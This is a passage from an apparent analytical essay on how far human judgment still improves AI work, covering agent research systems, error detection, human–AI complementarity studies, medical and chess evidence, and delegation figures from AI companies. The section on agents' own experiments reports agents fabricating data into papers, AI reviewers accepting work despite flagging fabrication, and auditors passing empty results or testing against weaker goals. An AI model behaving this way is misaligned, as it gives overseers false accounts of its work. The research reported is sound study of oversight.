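His other three papers fit that conclusion less well. ChatGPT found the errors in two of the proofs on the first prompt, and for one of them it gave a fix that Toda considers more elegant than the one he published. On the remaining paper, both ChatGPT and Claude gave the right answer immediately, though the question had hinted at the problem. The published corrections to these papers were older, so the models may have been trained on them. Toda therefore relies most on the test with Tirole's paper, for which he turned off ChatGPT's memory and web search, but a draft of that correction had also been online since July 2025. His conclusion about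 sensing rests on one fairly clean case, tested on one date, and more capable models have come out since.

The models fell short of the rare expert who suspects the right step, but so do most economists. Two specialists found the flaw, which other readers had apparently missed for four decades. Toda reports that ten referees and advisers assessed a paper of his that contained a faulty proof, and that none of them seemed to have read the proofs. He thinks a reasonably competent person with ChatGPT Pro would already do better than a typical referee.

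### What agents missed in their own experiments

In longer projects, an agent has to notice problems in work that nobody else has looked at. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents propose research ideas, run experiments, audit each other's work and write papers. The system ran for three months across more than ten fields. From this run, the researchers listed 22 kinds of failure and classed ten as invisible, meaning that no agent in the system noticed them and only a human scientist with enough knowledge of the field could.

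Some of these failures would be hard for a person to overlook. In one project, a robot never touched its target in 1,280 attempts, and the system recorded every attempt as normal. The agents treated videos of grippers closing on empty air as valid evidence. In another case, a programmer's error had reversed a search procedure so that it pursued the worst option at every step. When asked why the results were poor, the system gave a plausible account of how the search was exploring but never checked the values it was maximising. It also failed to notice when it had drifted into safe, dull research questions.

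Sun and colleagues title this part of their paper "Where Human Judgment Is Irreducible", but they also call the boundary "a snapshot". They expect better models to notice failures that are invisible today, and predict that every future measurement will show the boundary receding. The prediction is plausible, but they have measured the boundary only once, so their list can't support it or the word "irreducible".

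The classification is also rough. The main list says giving up too early is visible and can be fixed by adding a reviewing agent, but a summary grid puts it among the invisible failures that the system can't address. The researchers judged visibility themselves, from projects they were supervising, and no separate group of scientists checked the same files to see what they would catch. People also let AI errors through at work.

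One episode suggests that the way the agents were arranged was sometimes to blame. According to a case study the system wrote about its own project, an auditing agent passed a failed experiment whose results files were all empty, because it had counted the folders without opening the files. Its other 104 reports had all condemned the work, so its alarms were of little use to the researchers. The researchers found the problem the next morning. They then gave a single model the same task, and it caught the error immediately. If the case study is accurate, the model could find the fault, but the system failed to use that ability.

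Agents also stop work after passing checks that are too easy. Sun and colleagues cite a benchmark called DeployBench, in which 97 of 154 failures happened because the agent tested its work against a weaker goal than the task required. Similarly, the agents that wrote the automated policy papers did not notice the severe errors that an AI verifier later reported.

Models can also notice a problem and carry on regardless. In another study they cite, agents fabricated data and wrote it up as research papers, and panels of AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of the papers that used the most effective strategy. Adding an integrity check raised acceptance from 37% to 58%, because reviewers reported signs of fabrication and then recommended the paper anyway. This resembles Claude's behaviour on HiL-Bench. Being better at noticing problems would not help much in such cases unless the model also acted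 on them.

### Checking everything

People rely on suspicion partly because they can't check everything. The caseworker has time to investigate only one strange batch, so she needs a sense of which one to choose. An agent that can check every line of every letter for a few cents may find the same error without first suspecting it.

The strongest evidence here comes from software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents at the company. The checks in use at the time must have missed those bugs, since they went on to cause incidents. But we can't conclude from this figure that the automated reviewer is better than people overall, because the sample leaves out the bugs that people caught, some of which the reviewer might have missed. The sample also leaves out good changes, so the figure doesn't measure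 how often the reviewer would raise false alarms.

The number of software vulnerabilities found by AI models has risen quickly. In *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reported fixing 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found in the browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 a few months earlier. The two searches may have differed in length and cost, so the ratio doesn't measure how much the models improved. But specialists had examined this code for years and missed all these flaws.

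Published research also contains many errors that models can find. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker on published AI papers. In a sample of 60 papers, the checker flagged 316 possible mistakes, and human experts confirmed 263 (83%). Reviewers had presumably let most of these through, as economics referees had with the errors Refine found. The checker also misses real mistakes, and people disagreed with it and with each other about which mistakes mattered.

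Models did much worse on other tests. Sun and colleagues cite SPOT, a 2025 benchmark of known errors in published papers, on which the best model found 21% of the errors and only 6% of its reports were correct. The scoring probably explains part of the contrast with the 83% in *To Err Is Human*. The experts in that study accepted any genuine mistake, whereas SPOT has a fixed list of errors, so a genuine mistake that isn't on the list can count as a false alarm. Sun and colleagues also cite SoundnessBench, where models with an ordinary prompt rated 74% of weak submissions as sound. A model may do well when it has to list possible mistakes but still approve weak work when it gives a general verdict. These results come from different tests, so they don't form a trend.

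Even a machine reviewer has to decide how hard to look. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check figures that another AI system had extracted from companies' financial statements. The instructions priced each lookup at 3 minutes of work and each missed error at 10 hours. Nine lookups were enough to check everything, so if $q$ is the chance that a draft contains an error, a full check is worth its cost when

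$$600\,q > 9 \times 3, \quad \text{that is, } q > 4.5\%$$

The model checked more when the instructions gave a higher error rate, though it made too little use of partial checks. It could respond sensibly to risk, but the researchers had told it how high the risk was. When a batch looks odd to the caseworker, she is doing something close to estimating that risk herself.

Checking everything also requires knowing which checks to run. The forty letters would pass if a reviewer compared each figure with its source and each letter with the rules. To notice that the rents are identical, someone has to think of comparing the letters with each other. Once the agency has seen this fault, it can add that comparison to every batch and the agent will never miss it again, but the next problem may be of a different kind.

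### Whether training explains the failures

Trinh and Elfeki's team argue that models get too little training in noticing gaps. In most benchmarks and much of reinforcement learning, someone has made sure in advance that the task has a correct answer. A model that guesses a missing value correctly earns the same reward as one that would have asked for it, and a model that stops to object may earn nothing. After many thousands of such tasks, a model could well learn to assume that every task makes sense.

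If this is right, training on flawed tasks should help without making the model larger. The researchers tested this on Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that addressed a blocker, lost 0.1 for each useless or repeated question, and received a final reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. They trained it on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 it had not seen. After training, it asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on either database or software tasks also improved its questions about the other kind.

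The result supports the explanation, since the model stayed the same size. It is weaker evidence that the model learned to sense trouble. All the training tasks contained blockers, so the model could have learned simply that something is always missing and that it pays to keep asking. That lesson would transfer from databases to software too. The reward also encourages a good deal of asking. Counting only the points for questions, one is worth asking whenever

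$$0.3\,q - 0.1\,(1-q) > 0$$

where $q$ is now the chance that the question hits a blocker. The condition holds when $q$ is above 25%, and the bonus for finding blockers lowers the bar further. A busy appeals office might want a much higher one.

The large gains on the public ranking fit the same explanation, but scaling could also have produced them. Developers could have added training in asking questions, built larger models, changed the instructions, or done all three. Claude Opus 4.7 scored three points higher than Opus 4.6, which is within the margin of error, so a new model generation did not guarantee much improvement.

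Training on planted gaps may not help with the faults that Toda and the Agon researchers describe, because Tirole's proof leaves out no fact that a colleague could supply, and the robotics agents already had the videos. To notice those faults, a model needs a good idea of what a sound proof or a normal experiment looks like. Developers could also plant errors in proofs and data, or train on old papers that their authors later corrected. But people can only plant faults they have thought of. Each of HiL-Bench's blockers also had to have a single clear answer, while the caseworker's unease about a batch had no clear answer for an hour.

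Researchers could test the training explanation more fairly by mixing flawed tasks with many more sound ones and penalizing the model for every false alarm. They could then compare a small model trained on such a mixture with a larger one without that training, using kinds of fault that were new to both. If the small model noticed more of the faults, developers could narrow this gap by collecting better training tasks. If it noticed only the kinds of fault it had trained on, people would still have to find each new kind first.

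## AI alone compared with people using AI

A person can find faults that a model misses and still make the work worse. If the caseworker catches three bad letters but spoils five good ones, the agency would do better without her check. Her check helps only if she and the agent together do better than the agent alone. Researchers use the term "complementarity" for cases where a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone.

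A person working with an AI can stop doing better than the AI alone even while she is still better than it at some things. She has to combine what she knows with what the AI tells her, and the mistakes she makes in doing so can outweigh what her knowledge adds.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when this happens. In one example, a disease affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. When the doctor flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones. If the AI independently flags the same patient, the chance rises to 83%.

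Now suppose that the doctor and the AI read the same X-ray and that the same harmless shadows mislead them. In the extreme case, the AI flags exactly the patients the doctor flags. Its agreement then adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who treats it as an independent second opinion will believe the chance is 83%. This mistake is called correlation neglect. How much damage it does depends on the information overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

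Let $H$ be what the person knows and $A$ the AI's advice. Amin and colleagues show that, for common measures of error,

$$\text{gain from the advice} = v(A \mid H) - \text{loss from combining badly}$$

Here $v(A \mid H)$ is how much a perfect reasoner who knew $H$ would reduce their error by also seeing $A$. The loss is how far the real person falls short of that reasoner. If the loss is larger than $v(A \mid H)$, the person does worse with the AI than without it. Even if the person does better with the AI, the AI alone might have done better than both together.

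### When the person starts to do harm

Suppose the caseworker and the agent both estimate how many weeks an appeal will take. Each has some clues, such as a similar past case or a staffing figure, and every clue gives the true answer plus an independent random error. The precision of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error. If every clue has a precision of 1, the average of four clues has a precision of 4. Both also know how long appeals generally take, which adds as much precision as one more clue.

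The caseworker has four clues, so her expected squared error when she works alone is $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. An agent with $a$ clues has an error of $1/(1+a)$. Let the overlap be 0.25, so that she already has one in four of the agent's clues. She sees the agent's estimate but not the clues behind it. She then averages it with her own estimate as if the two shared nothing, weighting each by its precision. This gives her an error of

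$$\frac{1}{5+a} + \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times a}{(5+a)^2}$$

The first term would be her whole error if they shared no clues, and the second is the extra error from ignoring the fact that they share some.

| Agent's clues | Clues she also has | Error of agent alone | Her error using the agent | Error of a perfect combiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.136 | 0.135 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.111 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
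| 12 | 3 | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.075 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.059 |

These inputs are invented to illustrate the formulas and don't describe any real job.

With four clues each, the caseworker and the agent are equally good alone and much better together. When the agent has 12 clues, they include three of hers. Only her fourth clue is new, but she counts the other three twice. Combining their clues perfectly would still be slightly better than using the agent alone, but her double counting does more harm than the new clue does good. She starts to make the result worse when the agent's precision passes about 10.7, even though she still knows something it doesn't.

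In the last row, the agent has all four of her clues as well as the twelve that only it has. Even a perfect combiner adds nothing, because the agent has already used all sixteen.

The harm in this example is mild. Her error is about 3% larger than the agent's in the third row and 12% larger in the fourth. In every row, her error is still much smaller than the 0.200 she would have without the agent. A manager who checked only whether AI had improved her estimates would find that it had in every row, and would miss that she made the agent's estimates worse in the third and fourth.

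A higher overlap shortens the period in which the caseworker helps. At an overlap of 0.7, she and the agent together outperform either alone only while the agent's precision is between 2 and about 4.8. Below 2, the agent makes her do worse than she would alone. Above an overlap of 0.9, the two together never do best, however precise the agent is. The agency should then use the caseworker alone until the agent overtakes her, and the agent alone after that.

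### What the example takes for granted

Amin and colleagues hold the overlap fixed while the AI improves. In their model, a better AI gathers more clues at random from the same pool, so the share of its clues that the person already has stays about the same. They argue that this is reasonable while the AI's sources don't change, but that a new kind of data or a change in how people work could shift the overlap. If the agency gave its agent recordings of the caseworker's phone calls, for example, the agent would gain mostly clues she already had.

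A permanent gap between what the caseworker knows and what the agent can learn does not guarantee that the agency will need her. In this example, whether she keeps helping depends on the size of the gap. If the agent can never get two of her four clues, it can collect at most eight clues, and she goes on helping indefinitely. If only one is out of reach, it can collect up to twelve, and she ends up doing slight harm.

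The model also assumes that people never learn. Amin and colleagues call automation "ultimately unavoidable", but only if AI keeps improving while people get no better at using it. A caseworker could learn to give less weight to agreement that rests on shared evidence, and the agent could help by showing its clues as well as its estimate. In the third row, the two have 13 different clues between them, and someone who could pool them all would have an error of 0.071, lower than any figure in that row. The caseworker could also just repeat the agent's estimate, which would do no harm, but then she would contribute nothing.

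In other respects the model's assumptions favor people, because they include knowing exactly how reliable the AI is. If the caseworker trusted the agent's estimate only half as much as it deserved, she would begin to do harm at a precision of 8 instead of 10.7. The model also covers only questions somebody has already asked, so it omits the caseworker who objects to a deadline before anyone wants an estimate. It also leaves out the cost of her time.

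### Averages over many experiments

The best-known evidence on complementarity comes from before most people had used a language model. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

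People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64. But they did 0.23 worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

One research team in the sample found both patterns using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time. With the AI's help they reached 69%, which was still worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but their analysis can't test it.

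These results only partly fit the Amin model. In the worked example, the caseworker kept helping until the agent was far more precise than she was, but in the experiments, people on average made results worse when the AI was better than they were at the task. A higher overlap could explain this, because at an overlap of 0.7 the person helps almost only while she is more precise than the agent. People in such experiments often look at the same review or photograph as the AI, so a high overlap is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not measure it.

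Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have now repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they use AI agents to find studies, read them and extract the numbers, and they plan to keep the results up to date. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, this time by 0.35.

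The second figure is much less certain than the size of the collection suggests. Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and leaving out the outliers shrinks the loss to 0.20, so we can't conclude that the loss has grown since 2024. Using the better of two measured scores as the baseline also raises it slightly, because the higher score may be partly due to luck. The agents could have made mistakes too, and the researchers hand-checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of the AI systems in it must be well behind current ones.

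Both analyses mostly cover systems in which the AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision. This describes more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis. Only three of its experiments assigned some parts of the task to the person and others to the AI in advance, and they showed a small gain that could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, the combination did better where people and AI divided the work. The researchers call that finding exploratory because experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways. Still, correlation neglect can do little damage if the caseworker and the agent handle separate parts of a letter and neither has to weigh the other's opinion.

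### Radiologists who discount the AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. Seeing the history made the radiologists more accurate on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them.

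The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. They also gave the prediction too little weight, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes as people discounting the AI when it is right. The two errors don't cancel out. Someone who always underweights the AI will ignore it in cases where it is more accurate than she is, and someone who treats its prediction as independent will still be too confident when it agrees with her.

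Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists learn to avoid these errors, hospitals should send each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist who uses the AI. Radiologists would still have work, but few cases would combine their judgment with the AI's. The AI in the experiment was an image classifier that gave probabilities without explaining them, so a system that can discuss a case might lead to different errors.

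### Doctors and language models

Later medical trials mostly used language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The model was GPT-4, and according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, the comparison with the model alone was exploratory. The interval for the benefit of access ran from −4 to 8 points, so the trial could have missed a modest gain.

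The doctors' judgment explains at most part of the difference. A doctor who asked GPT-4 one narrow question never saw its answer to the full case, so she could not weigh that answer against her own.

A second trial tested 92 doctors on managing patients' care rather than diagnosing them. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes to each case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff and colleagues (2025) tested a Google model on 302 difficult published cases. Doctors working without help listed the right diagnosis among their top ten 34% of the time, compared with 52% for doctors using the model and 59% for the model alone. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone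 in any of these three studies.

These models are now several generations old. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* cites later work by Brodeur and colleagues, in which a reasoning model outperformed doctors on several tests, including one with real emergency cases. That raises the AI-alone baseline, but it doesn't show how well doctors would do with such a model's help. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the studies that tested doctors alone, AI alone and doctors with AI, and found that doctors with AI did not always outperform AI alone. They consider the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

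How the AI presents its advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors who saw a model's ordinary answer were 5 points more accurate than doctors without it, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but either difference could have been due to chance. Doctors who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were about 12 points more accurate. The reasoning lets a doctor see which findings the model relied on. This result is encouraging for people who want to keep doctors involved, but doctors would also improve if the reasoning simply persuaded them to follow a model that was usually right.

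Less experienced doctors often gain the most from AI support. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, it raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among less experienced doctors who weren't stroke specialists, and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists. Expert specialists showed no significant gain. The Amin model also predicts that advice adds less the more a person already knows. But senior doctors can also improve substantially. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, they went from 59% to 83%, and mid-career doctors went from 42% to 69%. Such large gains are a good reason to give doctors AI, but they aren't evidence that doctors add anything to what the AI can do alone, because a weak doctor who copied a strong model would show the largest gain.

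Written cases also remove an advantage doctors normally have. Someone has already examined the patient, decided which details matter and typed them up, so the model reads everything the doctor reads. This is close to the last row of the caseworker example, where even a perfect combiner adds nothing, except that a doctor can still draw on her training and experience. In a clinic, she might also notice that the patient is short of breath or is giving the answers his wife expects. The radiologists' gain from the clinical history suggests that such information can matter a lot.

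Trials with real patients keep that information but rarely include a condition with AI alone. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025. Clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, worked with or without a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The model was safe, and any benefit was probably modest. Every patient saw a clinician, so the trial didn't test how the model would do alone.

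### Human checkpoints in social science

AI can advise a person, as it does the doctor, or agents can do the whole job while a person approves it at fixed points, as the caseworker does with her queue of letters. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested the second arrangement on empirical social science. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced complete studies from four datasets. In one version they worked unsupervised from research question to manuscript. In the other, fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the question, the method for separating cause from correlation, and the decision to publish.

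Three experts then looked for critical failures, such as invented references or conclusions that the results didn't support. They found at least one in 72 of the 100 unsupervised runs and in 16 of the 100 supervised ones. This is a large difference with the same underlying model, but the two versions differed in more than the person. A smaller experiment with 80 runs separated the checkpoints from the fixed code:

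| Failed runs | With human checkpoints | Without human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The checkpoints appear to help in both rows, but the evidence is weak. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 4 and 7 about half the time. Across both rows, 13 of 40 runs failed with checkpoints and 21 of 40 failed without them, which suggests a benefit but does not establish one. The fixed code made at least as much difference as the people did.

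The scoring also favours the checkpoints. When a person refused to approve a study because of a flaw, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as a success because the system had kept a bad claim from being published. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid bad papers, but a person who rejected everything would have a perfect record. In the supervised version, 35% of runs lacked a credible method for identifying causes, but only 16% counted as failures, presumably because a person had stopped many of the others. This difference would matter to an agency, because its claimants still need letters after a person rejects a flawed draft.

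One of the cases does show what a person can contribute. The agents compared rural and urban people to measure how a rural health insurance scheme in China had affected inflammation. A standard test showed that the two groups had already been moving apart before the scheme began, which invalidated the comparison. The early drafts reported this problem but played it down. The agents had found it without help, but after several rounds of review a person judged it decisive and refused to approve the study.

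The largest improvement came on a register of households from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. On UK Biobank, a health database that thousands of papers have used, failures fell from 64% to 12%. This fits Zhu and colleagues' prediction that supervision would matter most for data unlike anything in the model's training, but they treat the pattern as only suggestive because each condition had just 25 runs.

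The experiment had no condition in which a stronger AI system made the same three decisions, and none in which people did the research alone. It therefore shows that an unsupervised agent does worse than a supervised one, but not that the supervisor has to be human. In the main comparison, the checkpoints also came with AI approval agents that the unsupervised version lacked, so the person's decisions may not explain all of the improvement.

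In a companion study, *pAI-Econ-claude*, the same team (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared ordinary AI-written economic theory with theory from a system that had both AI checks and human checkpoints. Two evaluators, one of them an AI model, preferred the checked version on four tasks out of five. The largest improvement came on a task whose instructions falsely described the American candy market as a monopoly. The unchecked agent built its model on that premise. In the checked version, an AI reality check rejected the premise, and the researcher confirmed the rejection. On the fifth task, about education and migration, the checks led to a tidier model that left out much of what was interesting. Five tasks are too few to settle anything, but on the task that improved most, the AI found the problem and the person mainly had to confirm it.

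### What happened to chess teams

Chess offers the longest record of people working with machines that had overtaken them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov, with each using a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers had removed most of Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

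In 2005, an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They were very good at directing their programs to look more deeply at the positions that needed it. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong computer alone. Many people have since used this story to argue that teams of humans and machines will stay ahead of machines alone in other fields.

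Teams of people and chess programs still did better than programs alone in a large online event in 2014, but by most accounts a program without human help won a similar one in 2017. Programs had become better at the things the amateurs had done for them, such as deciding where to spend their time. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation allows computer help, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. A strong player may still improve an occasional move, but this hardly ever changes the result.

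In chess, people therefore kept adding value to human-computer teams for well over a decade after the best program surpassed the best player, but then added little or nothing. As the agent gains clues in the caseworker example, the human contribution follows the same pattern. Anyone who measured the value of chess teams in 2005 would have found a real benefit, but it did not last.

Chess, however, is a poor guide to how long people working with AI will outperform AI alone in other fields. The rules of chess never change, but an ombudsman can forbid a sentence in a benefits letter that was acceptable last week. Chess players and programs both see the whole board, so players have no information that programs lack, and they had nothing to add once programs learned to use the position better. Every game also ends in a clear result that a program can learn from at once, while feedback on a benefits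 letter is scarce and slow.

These differences give the caseworker reason to expect that her corrections will stay useful for longer than the chess amateurs' help did. The same differences also make it harder to know when her corrections have stopped being useful. Chess players learned from tournament results within a few years that their help no longer counted for much. The agency has no such results, so if the caseworker's corrections began to do more harm than good, it would find out only by sometimes sending the agent's letters without them and comparing the outcomes.

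## How much judgment workplaces now leave to AI

Few organisations have run the comparison that the benefits agency would need, in which some of the agent's letters go out without the caseworker's corrections. People are nevertheless stepping back from agents' work. If the caseworker steps back because the agent no longer makes mistakes she would catch, the gap has closed. But she might also step back because she is tired of checking, has too much to check or has lost the skill.

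Ordinary workplace records can't separate these reasons. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in a share $e$ of its letters, and the caseworker notices a share $d$ of the mistakes. The agency's records show only her corrections, which come to

$$e \times d$$

of all letters. If $e$ is 15% and $d$ is 80%, she corrects 12 letters in 100 and lets 3 bad ones through. A year later, she corrects only 3 in 100. Perhaps the agent's error rate has fallen to about 4% and she is as alert as ever, so fewer than one bad letter in 100 gets through. Or perhaps the agent is no better and she now notices one mistake in five, so 12 get through. Her manager sees three corrections either way.

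### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies use their own agents heavily and publish figures on how much they delegate. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure is weak evidence of how much judgment was delegated, since an engineer may still have decided what the code should do.

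Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks is more relevant, because the engineer isn't sure what the answer to those tasks will look like. It reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the system and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days.

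A Claude model scores the sessions, as in the company's test of 129 research decisions. It counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. This partly recreates the caseworker's problem, because an engineer who stops looking for mistakes also stops correcting them, so the score can rise even if the agent hasn't changed. The tasks also vary from month to month. Engineers may have learned which problems to hand over, which would raise the score, or they may have started handing over harder ones, which would lower it.

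Claude has improved at part of this work. Anthropic tests every new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But people set the goal and the scoring in advance, so the test leaves out most of the judgment that open-ended work requires.

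In September 2026, Anthropic made the broader claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. That figure was for August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise Claude when it leads, and Anthropic again used its own models to make the ratings. A measure with a threshold like this can also jump after a modest underlying change, because Claude may go from helping to leading on many tasks at about the same time.

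OpenAI's figures show that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully over six months needed at least one human intervention (Irtafax, *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*). That figure counts a clarified instruction the same as a full rescue, and it excludes failed tasks, so agents completed less than half of all such tasks alone. Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the process of running a trained model.

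OpenAI also sorted its agents' work into six phases, from choosing a research direction to communicating results. Agent use grew between January and August 2026, but agents still rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Usage records can't show whether this is because agents are bad at planning or because researchers prefer to do it themselves.

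These figures come from private records of staff at work, so outsiders can question the methods but cannot recalculate the results. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, criticises the use of such surveys because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from staff. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) gives an example from a 2025 METR trial, in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them faster.

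### How far users let agents run

Users outside the AI companies are also loosening their control, and better models are only part of the reason. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. That growth was smooth across model releases, whereas it should have jumped with each release if users had been responding only to better models.

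Individual users also let Claude Code act without asking more often as they gain experience, from about 20% of sessions among people who have used it fewer than 50 times to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Some of them may just be changing a default setting they never liked.

People are also less involved in complex work. Among agents that Anthropic's customers had built, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Agents make more mistakes on complex tasks, so we would expect the opposite if people withdrew only where they had nothing to add. Anthropic's explanation is that nobody can approve every step when a task has hundreds, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who trust the agent more. Anthropic could see only individual actions, though, so a person may have reviewed the finished work later.

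Experienced users interrupt Claude more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring. That may be right, but a user who reviews each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while a user who has turned approvals off has to interrupt. Some of the increase may therefore be objections that users would otherwise have made by refusing requests.

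Many interruptions have nothing to do with judgment. In a sample of 500,000 sorted by Claude, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. When Claude stopped on its own, it lacked passwords or access in 12% of cases and was requesting approval in 11%. Like the caseworker, these users were partly supplying information and authority.

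The best evidence that people intervened less because the agent had improved comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Inattention could explain the fewer interventions, but we would not expect it to double the success rate unless the scoring also missed the errors that staff overlooked.

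### The decisions people keep

Users now leave most of the smaller decisions to AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change.

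The division of work suggests where people think their contribution matters, but it doesn't show that people plan better than Claude. A user has to say what she wants even if the agent is better at everything else, and some planning decisions do little more than state what the user wants.

A user's expertise also seems to affect the result. When the model rated the user a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests. For users rated intermediate or higher, 28% to 33% did. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of those with novices and 15% of those with experts still ended in success with such evidence. Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the work. But the model judged expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went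 badly could have made its user look like a novice.

### Human callers behind Meta's agent

Outside software, some companies have brought people back into work they had given to AI. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can phone American businesses to book appointments, check stock or get quotes. In an internal test, Meta let Muse hand calls to human contractors. A Meta vice-president reported that the human callers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time, according to internal posts seen by Reuters and summarised by Shivam in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*. AI-only calls succeeded less often, but the article doesn't give their rate.

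Even an exact figure would mix different causes. One employee wrote that an insurance company kept hanging up when it recognised an AI caller. The agent might have handled the conversation well if the insurer had stayed on the line. Meta has said it will release the feature with proper disclosures, so a more natural voice may not help much, and the gap would close only if businesses became willing to talk to machines.

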